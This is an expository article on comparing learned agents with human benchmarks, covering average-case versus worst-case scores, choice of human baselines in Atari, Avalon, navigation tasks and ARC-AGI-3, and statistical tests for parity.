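# Average-case and worst-case evaluation of learned agents against human benchmarks

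## What average human performance means for a learned agent

Learned agents at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found their way through simulated 3D mazes about as well as people did on average. But *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reported that the same agents completely failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes.

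The two findings are compatible because an average measures how often an agent succeeds overall, not where it fails. Claims that a game player, a driving system or a computer-using program has reached human level usually rest on such an average, so it matters what the average includes.

An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a maze, a racetrack or a computer desktop. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a cycle in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before choosing again. A learned agent acquired its policy through training. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the agents discussed here, an algorithm adjusts the policy towards behaviour that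 earns more reward.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a starting situation to success, failure or the time limit. Each episode yields a score, which may be a count of points or simply 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for not reaching it. The test distribution is the rule the evaluator uses to draw starting situations, including how often each kind comes up. For mazes, it is typically a program that generates random layouts. The training distribution may be different. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent trained on a fixed set of 200 game levels and tested on the full range of levels.

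### Three quantities

Let x denote a particular starting situation, such as one maze with its start and goal, and X a situation that the evaluator draws at random from the test distribution. Two attempts at the same maze can still turn out differently, so Z denotes all the randomness in the agent and its surroundings. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses this division to study rare failures, where the experimenter can choose x but neither observes nor controls Z. The score of an episode is S(x, Z).

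If the agent attempted the same maze again and again, its scores there would settle to an expected value,

s(x) = E[S(x, Z)],

where E stands for the average over whatever is random inside the brackets. Average-case performance is the average of these values over the test distribution:

J = E[s(X)].

Worst-case performance needs a set A of allowed situations. It is the expected score in the least favourable member of that set:

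W(A) = the smallest s(x) among all x in A.

For the failure probability, the evaluator first defines a failure and sets c(x, Z) to 1 when an episode ends in it and to 0 otherwise. The chance of failure in situation x is f(x) = E[c(x, Z)], and the failure probability over the whole test distribution is

p = E[f(X)].

When the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J equals 1 − p, so the average and the failure probability carry the same information. With more detailed scores, J no longer determines p. Uesato and colleagues tested a driving agent in a racing simulator. They rewarded it for speed along the centre of the track and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. Such an agent could drive faster, crash slightly more often, and end up with both a higher J and a higher p.

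W(A) still averages over Z, so it is the expected score in the worst maze, not the score in the worst single episode observed. Some researchers train agents for J and others for W. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robust reinforcement learning as looking for the best policy in the worst-case environment, and generalisable reinforcement learning as looking for one that does well in the average case.

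### Two ways to succeed 95% of the time

Suppose a person and an agent attempt mazes from the same test distribution, and each succeeds in 95% of episodes. The person has a 5% chance of failing each maze, through a wrong turn or a memory lapse. The agent solves 95% of the mazes every time and never solves the other 5%.

For the person, f(x) is 0.05 in every maze, so p is 0.05. For the agent, f(x) is 0 in most mazes and 1 in a twentieth of them, so p is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, which is again 0.05. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and with A containing every maze in the test distribution, the comparison comes out like this:

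| Quantity | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, J | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Failure probability, p | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected score in the worst maze, W(A) | 0.95 | 0 |
| Chance of failing twice in two attempts at one randomly drawn maze | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the score due to chance within a maze | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Variance of the score due to differences between mazes | 0 | 0.0475 |

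A score that is 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, for both the person and the agent. The last two rows use the law of total variance to split this into the average variance within a maze and the variance of s(x) between mazes. The person's variance comes entirely from chance within each maze, while the agent's comes entirely from which maze it gets.

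An ordinary test, with a new maze for every episode, cannot distinguish a person who has a 5% chance of failing any maze from an agent that always fails the same 5% of mazes, however many episodes it includes. Each episode has an independent 5% chance of failure in both cases, so a thousand episodes produce about fifty failures either way, with the same spread. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst stated fraction of episodes, doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0 for both at the 5% level. Testing each maze twice does reveal the difference. Out of a thousand mazes, the person would fail both attempts on two or three, and the agent on about fifty.

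In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about tests of computer-using agents, whose results are usually reported as a mean success rate. Accuracy alone, they argue, cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. To measure the difference, they ran each task five times and calculated outcome consistency as the average of (2q − 1)² over tasks, where q is the success rate on each task. With the true success rates from the example, the person would score 0.81, and the agent would score a perfect 1 despite never solving some of the tasks.

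The agent's pattern isn't obviously worse than the person's. If a second attempt is possible, the person does better, because two tries raise the person's success rate to 99.75% and leave the agent's at 95%. But if someone can recognise the hopeless mazes in advance and send them elsewhere, the agent never fails on the rest, whereas no such sorting would improve the person's success rate. Rabanser and colleagues lean towards the agent's pattern when they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference depends on knowing where the failures are, which an average score doesn't show.

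The average limits how common bad mazes can be, but not how bad the worst one is. If p is 0.05, the agent can fail half the time or more in at most 10% of the test distribution, since a larger share of such mazes would alone push p above 0.05. In general, the share of situations with f(x) of at least t cannot exceed p/t.

A human average also depends on which people are tested. A group average of 95% could come from players who all fail occasionally, or from a group in which most never fail and a few get lost in nearly every maze. The example avoids this ambiguity by using one person.

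### Parity on which mazes?

Average parity means that an agent and a human group have equal average scores, within a stated margin, on a particular test distribution. Changing only the test distribution can create or destroy parity. If the agent never solves a share h of the mazes and always solves the rest, its average is 1 − h. At h = 5%, it ties with the person. If the maze generator produced mazes the agent can't solve 1% of the time, the agent would average 99% against the person's 95%. If it produced them 20% of the time, the agent would average 80%.

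How often each situation appears in a test distribution often reflects what was convenient to program. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues began the maze study in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* out of concern that the distribution might contain biases that cause agents to fail in particular cases despite high average performance.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people on Atari games whose memory they had altered to make small changes, most of them simplifications. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This hardly matters to a human player, but agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down in the original game.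 That shortcut works in every episode under the original test distribution, so the average score does not reveal it.

The researchers also had about 130 people each play one of 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes under evaluation, then played a changed version for another 15. Human scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents scored much lower on most of the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

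This is good evidence that parity on the original games does not carry over to close variations of them. It can't reliably show how often such gaps occur, because the researchers chose those 15 variations partly for how badly most agents did on them. Over a wider selection of variations, IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players, so one could still truthfully call it superhuman, on average, on the changed games.

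### The worst case of what?

Unlike an average, a worst-case score depends only on which situations are in the set A, not on how often they occur. If A includes even one maze with the goal sealed behind walls, W(A) is 0 for every agent and every human. Nearly everyone's worst-case score is perfect if A contains only a single straight corridor. An agent's worst-case score of 0 is therefore meaningless unless the evaluator specifies which situations were allowed.

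Uesato and colleagues searched for failures only within the agent's training distribution, which they designed carefully. Twelve numbers described each racetrack, and the generator discarded tracks that crossed themselves. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, they took starting poses from recordings of another agent's movements and excluded any recording that ended in a fall, so that standing was feasible from every pose.

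Another way to handle impossible situations is to measure regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best score achievable in the same environment. Regret is zero in a sealed maze because nobody could have done better there. Google Research's *PAIRED*, which describes a method for generating training environments, contrasts a method based on regret with an adversary that minimises the agent's score.

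The set also depends on how finely the evaluator describes a situation. The person in the 95% example has a worst case of 0.95 only because momentary lapses belong to Z. If a situation included the state of the person's attention, some situations would be certain failures and the person's worst case would also be 0. An evaluator can move part of Z into x in a simulator by fixing the random seed, but can't do this for people. A comparison of worst cases has to describe situations at the same level of detail for the agent and the person.

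### Rare, systematic and catastrophic failures

A failure is rare when p, the agent's overall probability of failure, is small. The typical humanoid agent in the tests by Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which is rare by most standards. A failure is systematic when f(x), the probability of failure in situation x, is high in particular situations, so that the agent is likely to fail again whenever it meets them. We can't tell from p whether failures are systematic, because an agent that always fails in one situation in a million has the same p as an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any situation.

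A catastrophic failure is an outcome so bad that many successful episodes do not make up for it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each good mile counts as 1 unit and an accident as minus 100 million, the expected value of a mile turns negative once the probability of an accident exceeds roughly one in 100 million. The true average therefore reflects catastrophic failures if the score weights them properly, but not if the score records only "completed" or "not completed", because a crash then counts the same as a missed turn.

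Each experimental study sets its own criterion for catastrophe, and some define it broadly. Uesato and colleagues counted any contact with a wall, or a humanoid's head dropping below 0.7 metres. Ruderman and colleagues applied the word to agents that didn't find the goal in a simple maze. By the definition above, running out of time in a maze is catastrophic only if something important depended on reaching the goal.

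Failures can be systematic, rare or catastrophic, and these properties occur in most combinations. The agent in the 95% example fails systematically, but one episode in twenty is hardly rare, and its failures may be harmless. A software agent that garbles every date in one format has a systematic and mostly harmless fault. If a car crashes after a freak gust of wind on a road where it would normally have been fine, the failure is rare and catastrophic but not systematic. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of their overall reliability score, since averaging would barely lower the score of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

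## Choosing and measuring the human benchmark

In the maze example, we assumed that the person succeeded 95% of the time. An evaluator working with real people has to decide whom to test and under what conditions. On Atari games, the choice of person alone can change the human score by a factor of more than forty.

### Beginners, testers and record holders

Parity with novices means that the agent does as well as people who have just learned the controls. The Atari players in the study by Delfosse and colleagues were close to novices, since they had practised only briefly. A claim about typical adults needs a representative sample, which is hard to get from volunteers who enjoy video games or work near the researchers. If professionals normally do the job, the agent should match professionals, because matching a beginner is weak evidence that it could replace them. Parity with a record means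 that the agent does as well as the best performance anyone has achieved.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind compared their Atari agent with a single professional games tester. For years afterwards, researchers used the tester's scores as the human level, with random play as 0% and the tester as 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, called this a beginner's baseline. They looked up the world records for 58 games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the same scale. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200%. When they set the world record as 100% instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

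The time limit on games explains very little of that gap. Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes, whereas people had set the records over several hours. This could matter because the score grows with playing time in games where a good player never dies. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and tested it with and without the limit. Its median was 2.61% of the record with the 30-minute limit and 2.83% without one.

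A record is also the best of many attempts by many people, while an agent's reported score is usually an average. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 attempts would typically lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, even if every attempt came from the same player. Beating the record on average is therefore a very strong result, but an agent that falls well short of the record may still play as well as the record holder usually does.

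*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) likewise rejected the claim that an agent is superhuman once it beats the usual human baseline on all 57 standard games, and argued that it should also learn as efficiently as people. Rainbow, for example, trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Such long training is a reasonable objection to saying that an agent learns like a person. It matters less when evaluating how well the finished agent performs, because the agent keeps what it learned.

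### Testing people in Avalon

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) describes its human trials in enough detail to show how smaller decisions affect the result. Avalon is a survival game set in program-generated 3D worlds, where the player has to reach food while avoiding cliffs and predators. The test set has 1,000 worlds, 50 for each of 20 tasks, and at least five people played each world.

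The 32 players were volunteers whose experience of similar games ranged from none to significant. They spent about three hours on setup and practice, including at least two practice worlds per task, and then about seven hours on the test worlds. Each received either $30 an hour or a virtual-reality headset worth $300, and the three best players won prizes of $200, $100 and $50. The prizes were meant to keep players concentrating through monotonous work. They also make it harder for an agent to match the players, who might otherwise have stopped trying.

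Players and agents had the same time limit, which was 5, 10 or 15 minutes depending on the task. The software translated the players' movements into the same set of actions that the agents used. But the agents received images of only 96 by 96 pixels, with a depth reading for each pixel, while the players looked through a headset.

Players could restart a world after failing or getting stuck, and restarts did not count towards the five playthroughs. This rule reduced stress on the volunteers, but it may also have removed some failures from the data and raised the human average.

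The researchers also changed the test set based on human results. After the first round, nobody had completed 26 of the worlds. People solved 20 of these in further attempts, nine of them only after the same person had tried more than once. The researchers replaced the other six, although only one was impossible and the other five were just very difficult. Replacing six worlds in a thousand hardly affects an average, but it would affect a comparison of worst cases, because the researchers removed the worlds where people did worst without doing the same for agents.

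Human players on Avalon scored zero in 962 of the 6,145 recorded episodes, or about 16%. An agent at "human level" on Avalon would therefore match people who sometimes score zero.

### Navigation baselines

For navigation, researchers have measured people in two common tasks, following directions and searching for objects. Room-to-Room, the best-known test of following directions, consists of written routes through scanned buildings. For *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which introduced the test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, followed 1,390 of these routes, a third of the test set. They moved by clicking on nearby viewpoints and earned a bonus for stopping within 3 metres of the goal, the benchmark's definition of success. *Which way is 'right'?* (2023) gives the human success rate on the test set as 86%.

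A newer version of the task replaces the clicks between viewpoints with small steps and turns. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 14 recent AI models and one person on the same 100 episodes of this version. The person and the models saw one forward-facing image at a time, had four commands, and received no signal when something blocked their way. The person succeeded in 94% of episodes, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in 83%. On RxR-CE, a related benchmark, the human tester reached 83% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 89%.

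The best model is 11 points behind the newer human figure of 94%, but an evaluator who used the older figure of 86% would conclude that it had nearly caught up with people. We can't tell how much of the difference between the two figures comes from the people tested, because the episodes and the controls also changed.

One hundred episodes is also a small sample. With 94 successes, a 95% confidence interval for this tester's success rate runs from about 87% to 97%, and other people's rates could fall outside it. The model leads by six points on RxR-CE, but the standard error of the difference is about five points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so it would be premature to call that result superhuman.

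In object search, the instruction is simply to find, say, a sink or a television. The usual scoring program accepts a stop only near one of the viewpoints that annotators marked around each object. Zhou and colleagues had one volunteer without a research background attempt 100 episodes on each of three benchmarks, and scored the same stops under several criteria:

| Volunteer's success rate | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
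|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 m of a marked viewpoint | 43% | 55% | 29% |
| Within 0.25 m | 79% | 77% | 64% |
| Within 1 m | 85% | 89% | 71% |
| Within 1 m, or with the target in view | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Volunteer's own judgement | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |

The volunteers thought they had found nearly everything, and they were mostly right under the looser criteria. Many of the attempts counted as failures at 0.1 metres failed because of where the annotators put their marks. Changing the criterion can also reverse a comparison. On MP3D, GPT-6 Astra scores 66% to the volunteer's 71% at 1 metre, but 89% to 85% when a stop with the target in view also counts. An AI model judged what was in view and no human independently checked its judgements, so the second comparison deserves some caution too.

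Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, measured what they called an expert baseline for object search. The experts were robotics researchers who had never done this task. After a short practice session, they succeeded in 98.0% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for the best learned system. It isn't clear that their expertise helped much, since most adults are practised at finding household objects such as sofas.

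Wang and colleagues used only part of the 1,000-episode test set to stop participants memorising the buildings. They chose episodes on which their agent scored almost the same as on the whole set. This keeps the agent's average representative, but the chosen episodes may not be equally typical for people and may not include the agent's worst ones.

The comparison also depends on which aids the agent and the human are allowed to use. When Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a mapping tool and a program that suggested places to walk, its success rate at following directions rose from 82% to 88%. This closed about half the gap with the human tester, but the tester had neither aid.

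To compare decisions, the test should give the person exactly the agent's view and controls, though this handicaps the person, who could normally glance sideways and feel a collision. If the choice is between sending a robot or a person down a corridor, the person should be tested on foot.

### An average over people is not an average person

If nine people out of ten solve every maze and the tenth solves half, their average is 95%. An agent that solves 96% beats the human average but does worse than nine people out of ten. Showing that an agent is better than most people therefore requires each person's score, not just the mean.

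Pooling people also hides their individual weak spots. If each of twenty people always fails a different twentieth of the mazes and solves the rest, nineteen of them succeed in every maze, so the pooled success rate is 95% even in the worst case. Yet each person's worst case is 0%, the same as the agent's in the earlier example. The agent would look brittle compared with the pooled score, although it is no more brittle than any of the twenty people.

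This holds more generally. Let hᵢ(x) be person i's expected score in maze x. Then

the smallest value over x of [the average over i of hᵢ(x)] ≥ the average over i of [the smallest value over x of hᵢ(x)].

Each person does at least as well in every maze as in their own worst maze. The group's average in any maze, including the one where the group does worst, is therefore at least the average of those personal worst results. This means that comparing a single agent's worst case with the group's worst case is biased in favour of people, unless everyone does worst in the same maze.

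Testing an agent twice on each maze would reveal such habits, but people would remember the maze from their first attempt. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not let participants repeat episodes. No Avalon player saw the same world twice either. Mirrored or redecorated copies of a maze might work instead if they preserve whatever made it difficult.

The evaluator must also decide how much each person counts. Two Avalon players completed almost all 1,000 worlds, while most completed around 200, so those two have about a third of the weight in an average over episodes. They would have a sixteenth if the researchers first averaged each of the 32 players' scores, but that would give equal weight to the low-scoring players, who had attempted only a few, difficult worlds. When people play different worlds, a statistical model that estimates player skill and world difficulty together is better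 than either average.

### What a few episodes per person can establish

A modest trial can measure a human mean quite well if it includes enough people. Suppose m people each attempt k mazes, with a new maze every time. Let τ² be the variance of success rates between people, and σ² the average variance of a single person's results. The variance of the estimated mean is

τ²/m + σ²/(mk).

Adding episodes reduces only the σ² term, whereas adding people reduces both terms. Suppose half the population always succeeds and the other half succeeds 90% of the time. The mean is 95%, τ² is 0.0025 and σ² is 0.045. Testing thirty people for ten episodes each estimates the population mean with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Testing one person for 300 episodes gives a standard error of about 5 points, and no number of further episodes would bring it below 5.

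Three hundred episodes provide very little evidence about rare failures, however many people share them. If people fail catastrophically once in 1,000 episodes, the trial has a 74% chance of containing no such failure. If they do so once in 100,000 episodes, the chance is 99.7%, so a trial with no failures barely distinguishes two rates that differ a hundredfold. Even Avalon's 6,145 episodes would have a 54% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000. Ten episodes per person are also too few to show whether rare failures are spread across everyone or belong to a few people.

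Testing more volunteers would make it easier to estimate how often rare failures occur, but a paid trial with prizes may not reproduce the tiredness and distraction behind many human lapses. Rates of rare human failures have to come largely from records of real use, as they do for road crashes.

### A record that another team can repeat

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, includes a section on human baselines that also applies well to learned agents. Developers following it report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, the resources available and any differences from the AI's test. If they summarise human results with a different measure from the AI's, they explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers'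 reports from spring 2025 against the standard as a whole, and found that they reported many details inconsistently and that all three omitted a few.

For a learned agent, the minimum record should also cover the episodes themselves:

- the number of people, how the researchers recruited them, their relevant experience, and anyone whose results they excluded;
- the instructions, practice, pay and bonuses;
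- the view, controls, time limit and aids, with every difference from the agent's conditions;
- the exact situations and software version, who attempted which situations, and any that the researchers replaced because people failed them;
- the success criterion, the treatment of resets and abandoned attempts, and the method of averaging;
- the result of every episode, with an anonymous label for the player.

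Albrecht and colleagues published recordings of their players' movements, with random identifiers in place of names. Avalon's simulator is deterministic, so another team can replay those episodes and rescore them under a different rule.

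## Comparing episode scores with human scores

An evaluator's choices can determine whether the agent or the humans score higher on the same recorded episodes. The evaluator chooses how to score each episode, how to combine scores from different tasks, and how small a gap between agent and human counts as parity.

### Scoring one episode

The success rate is the number of successful episodes divided by the total. It gives the same credit to a robot that goes straight to the kitchen and one that searches every bedroom first. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure that also counts the detour, success weighted by path length (SPL), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. Over N episodes,

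SPL = (1/N) × the sum of Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent actually took. The max stops an episode from earning more than 1 when the agent halts slightly short of the goal but close enough to succeed.

For example, an agent might attempt three episodes in which the shortest path is 10 metres. It walks 10 metres to the goal in the first, earning 1, and 20 metres in the second, earning 0.5. It never finds the goal in the third, earning 0. Its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. A person who reaches the goal in 20 metres all three times also has an SPL of 0.5. The agent's success rate is 67% and the person's is 100%, so reporting SPL alone would hide the agent's failure in the third episode.

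SPL also compares every route with the shortest one, which a newcomer to the building could not have known. Someone who looks in two wrong rooms before finding the sink may have searched as well as anyone could. An SPL of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an agent is half as good as a person. To judge how good that score is, we need a human SPL from the same episodes.

Another common score in maze tests is the number of goals reached within a time limit. Each time the player reaches the goal, the program moves the player to a new starting point in the same maze. This score rewards players for learning the layout, but the result depends on how long they have to use what they learned. Suppose a person needs 50 seconds to find the goal the first time and 10 seconds each time after that, while the agent needs 20 seconds every time. The agent wins a one-minute episode by three goals to two, but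 the person wins a two-minute episode by eight to six.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

Atari games have no common unit, since a game of Pong ends at 21 points and scores in other games run into the hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore convert each game's result to a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random).

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. If random play earns 200 points, a person 1,200 and the agent 900, the agent's normalised score is (900 − 200)/(1,200 − 200), or 0.7.

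The human-normalized score becomes unstable when people do barely better than random play. If random play earns 10 points, a person 12 and the agent 22, the agent scores 6, or 600% of human level, though it beats the person by only ten points. The score depends just as much on the choice of human reference, as Toromanoff and colleagues showed when they replaced the games tester's scores with world records.

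To summarise many games, the evaluator has to combine the normalised scores. Suppose an agent scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 3 and 20 on eight games:

| Summary | Result | Compared with human level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.35 | Far above |
| Median | 1.05 | Slightly above |
| Interquartile mean | 0.93 | Slightly below |
| Mean after capping each game at 1 | 0.66 | Far below |

The mean is high because one game contributes 2.5 of the 3.35. The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores, so it would stay at 1.05 even if the agent scored 0 on its three worst games. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, here 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3.

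Capping stops a huge score in one game from making up for failure in another. The capped mean reaches 1 only if the agent is at or above human level in every game, so it is the best of the four for claiming that an agent matches people across a benchmark. It is a poor way to compare two agents far above human level, because both would score 1.

The cap has to apply to the agent's average in each game, not to single episodes. A person who alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 averages 1, but capping each episode would lower that to 0.75. An evaluator who caps single episodes should also cap the human scores in the same way, or people would score below the human benchmark.

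### Training runs and episodes

Much of today's reporting practice goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Its case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent learns each of 26 games from about two hours of play. Training the same algorithm twice can produce agents of quite different quality, because their starting weights and early experience differ. But training takes a lot of compute, so most researchers did only a few runs per game and reported the median normalised score without any measure of uncertainty.

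Agarwal and colleagues did 100 runs per game for several published algorithms. They then drew small subsets of those runs and treated each subset as a paper's whole experiment. The median score varied so much between subsets that some of the improvements researchers had claimed could have been due to luck. The median was also biased when there were few runs, so it was misleading to compare a paper that used three runs with one that used twenty.

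"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval with every summary score. To calculate the interval, researchers resample the runs within each game with replacement, recompute the summary thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The paper recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean of all the pooled runs, which varies less between experiments. It also plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, and proposes the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target such as human level.

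The interquartile mean works well for telling whether one algorithm beats another, but it is less suited to comparing an agent with people, because it drops the quarter of results where the agent falls furthest below human scores.

Variation between training runs matters when a claim is about the training method, because the claim has to cover other agents that the method might have produced. A company that intends to use one trained agent needs to know only how that agent does over many episodes. Suppose five training runs produce agents that succeed in 98%, 97%, 96%, 95% and 84% of 200 episodes each. The mean is 94%. If we treat the results as 1,000 independent episodes, the 95% interval is about 1.5 points either way. If we treat them as five runs, it is about 7 points either way, and more episodes per run would hardly narrow it.

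Researchers sometimes test all five agents and present the best one. That is reasonable if they then test that agent on new episodes. Its original 98% probably includes some luck, since they chose it for that score.

### Testing for parity

Suppose an agent succeeds in 188 of 200 episodes and people succeed in 190 of another 200 from the same test distribution. The agent is at 94% and the people are at 95%, a difference of −1 percentage point. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

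√(0.94 × 0.06/200 + 0.95 × 0.05/200) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −5.5 to +3.5 points.

A conventional significance test finds no difference here (p-value about 0.66), but this doesn't establish parity, because the data are also compatible with an agent that is 5 points worse than people. It is even easier to wrongly infer parity from a smaller test. If the agent succeeded in 17 of 20 episodes and people in 19 of 20, the difference would not be significant, although the interval would run from about −28 to +8 points.

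Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one, and their method also works here. Before the test, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable deficit. The agent is non-inferior to people if the whole interval for its score minus the human score lies above minus the margin. It is equivalent if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, which also rules out the agent being much better. Usually only non-inferiority matters, since few people would object to an agent that outperforms them.

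With a margin of 5 points, our agent fails the non-inferiority test by half a point. It would pass with a margin of 6, so the evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results. The evaluator also has to choose the confidence level in advance. Equivalence tests conventionally use a 90% interval, which here runs from −4.7 to +2.7 and fits inside a margin of 5. The same 400 episodes therefore establish equivalence under this convention, even though they fail to establish non-inferiority under another common one.

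People fail only 5% of the time in this example, so a margin of 5 points would accept an agent that fails almost twice as often. When failures have serious consequences, a margin of, say, 1 point makes more sense, but it requires a much larger test. If the agent and the people both truly succeed 95% of the time, the agent has an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin after about 300 episodes each. With a 1-point margin, the same chance requires about 7,400 episodes each.

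These calculations treat the 200 human episodes as independent, which they aren't if ten people played twenty each. If those ten people are drawn from the population in the previous section, where half the people never fail and the other half fail one time in ten, the interval widens to about −6.4 to +4.4.

### Giving people and the agent the same mazes

The evaluator can often get a narrower interval from the same number of episodes by having people and the agent attempt the same mazes. If a maze is unusually hard for both, it lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them alone. Suppose the 200 pairs come out like this:

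| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person succeeds** | 187 | 3 |
| **Person fails** | 1 | 9 |

The totals are the same as before, 188 and 190. But only the four mazes where one succeeded and the other failed tell us anything about the difference. Let b be the number that only the person solved, c the number that only the agent solved, and n the number of pairs. The standard error is

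√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is about 1 point. The 95% interval now runs from roughly −3 to +1, and the agent passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 5. Four mazes are few for this approximation, but a standard correction, which adds half a maze to each cell of the table, only moves the interval to −3.2 and +1.2.

Pairing doesn't narrow the interval if the agent and the people fail in different mazes. With no overlap, there would be 12 mazes that only the person solved and 10 that only the agent solved, and the interval would be −5.6 to +3.6, slightly wider than for independent samples. We should expect results closer to this when agents have unusual weaknesses, like the Atari agents that lost track of the ball once the opponent's paddle stopped moving. Pairing is still useful because it identifies the 12 mazes that only the agent failed, which are the obvious ones to run again.

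To compare SPL or points, the evaluator subtracts the human score from the agent's score in each maze, then calculates the mean and standard error of those differences. If several people attempted each maze, as in Avalon, the evaluator subtracts their average score for that maze.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against people

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that compares an agent with people on every level of every game. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

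The score counts actions, meaning moves that affect the game, and ignores any reasoning between them. Ten members of the public try each game once. For each level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the upper median as the human baseline, for example the third-best of five. If that baseline is h actions and the agent completes the level in a actions, the agent scores

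(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15, and 0 if it doesn't complete the level.

The foundation took the idea from SPL but made two changes. It compares agents with people on their first attempt rather than with the shortest solution, so the baseline includes the exploring that any newcomer has to do. It also squares the ratio, which penalizes wasted actions more heavily. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, notes that an agent taking twice as many actions as people keeps only 25% of the credit. Without the square, as in SPL, it would keep 50%.

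Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and needs twice as many actions on the fifth scores (10 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. If it never completes the fifth level, a separate cap limits its score to 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was on the others. The benchmark score is the average over games.

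To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would score at most 4% on the level. The effect could be much larger for an agent that is slow to understand a game but then plays it well, since players must complete each level to reach the next. In a five-level game, an agent that took six times the human baseline on level 1 and matched it on the other four would score about 94% without the limit, but 0 if stopping ends the game.

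A score of 100% is also well above what an average participant would get. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. If six of the ten complete a level and all earn the maximum of 115%, the group's average on that level is still only 69%. An agent could therefore score below 100% and still do better than most participants.

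The scoring rule has changed since the benchmark came out. When The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and the maximum score for a level was 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the foundation's April revision, which has the current rule, Opus 4.6 leads Gemini by 0.50% to 0.40%. It isn't clear that the new rule alone caused the switch, and gaps this small between scores below 1% mean little.

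### Two scores on the same day

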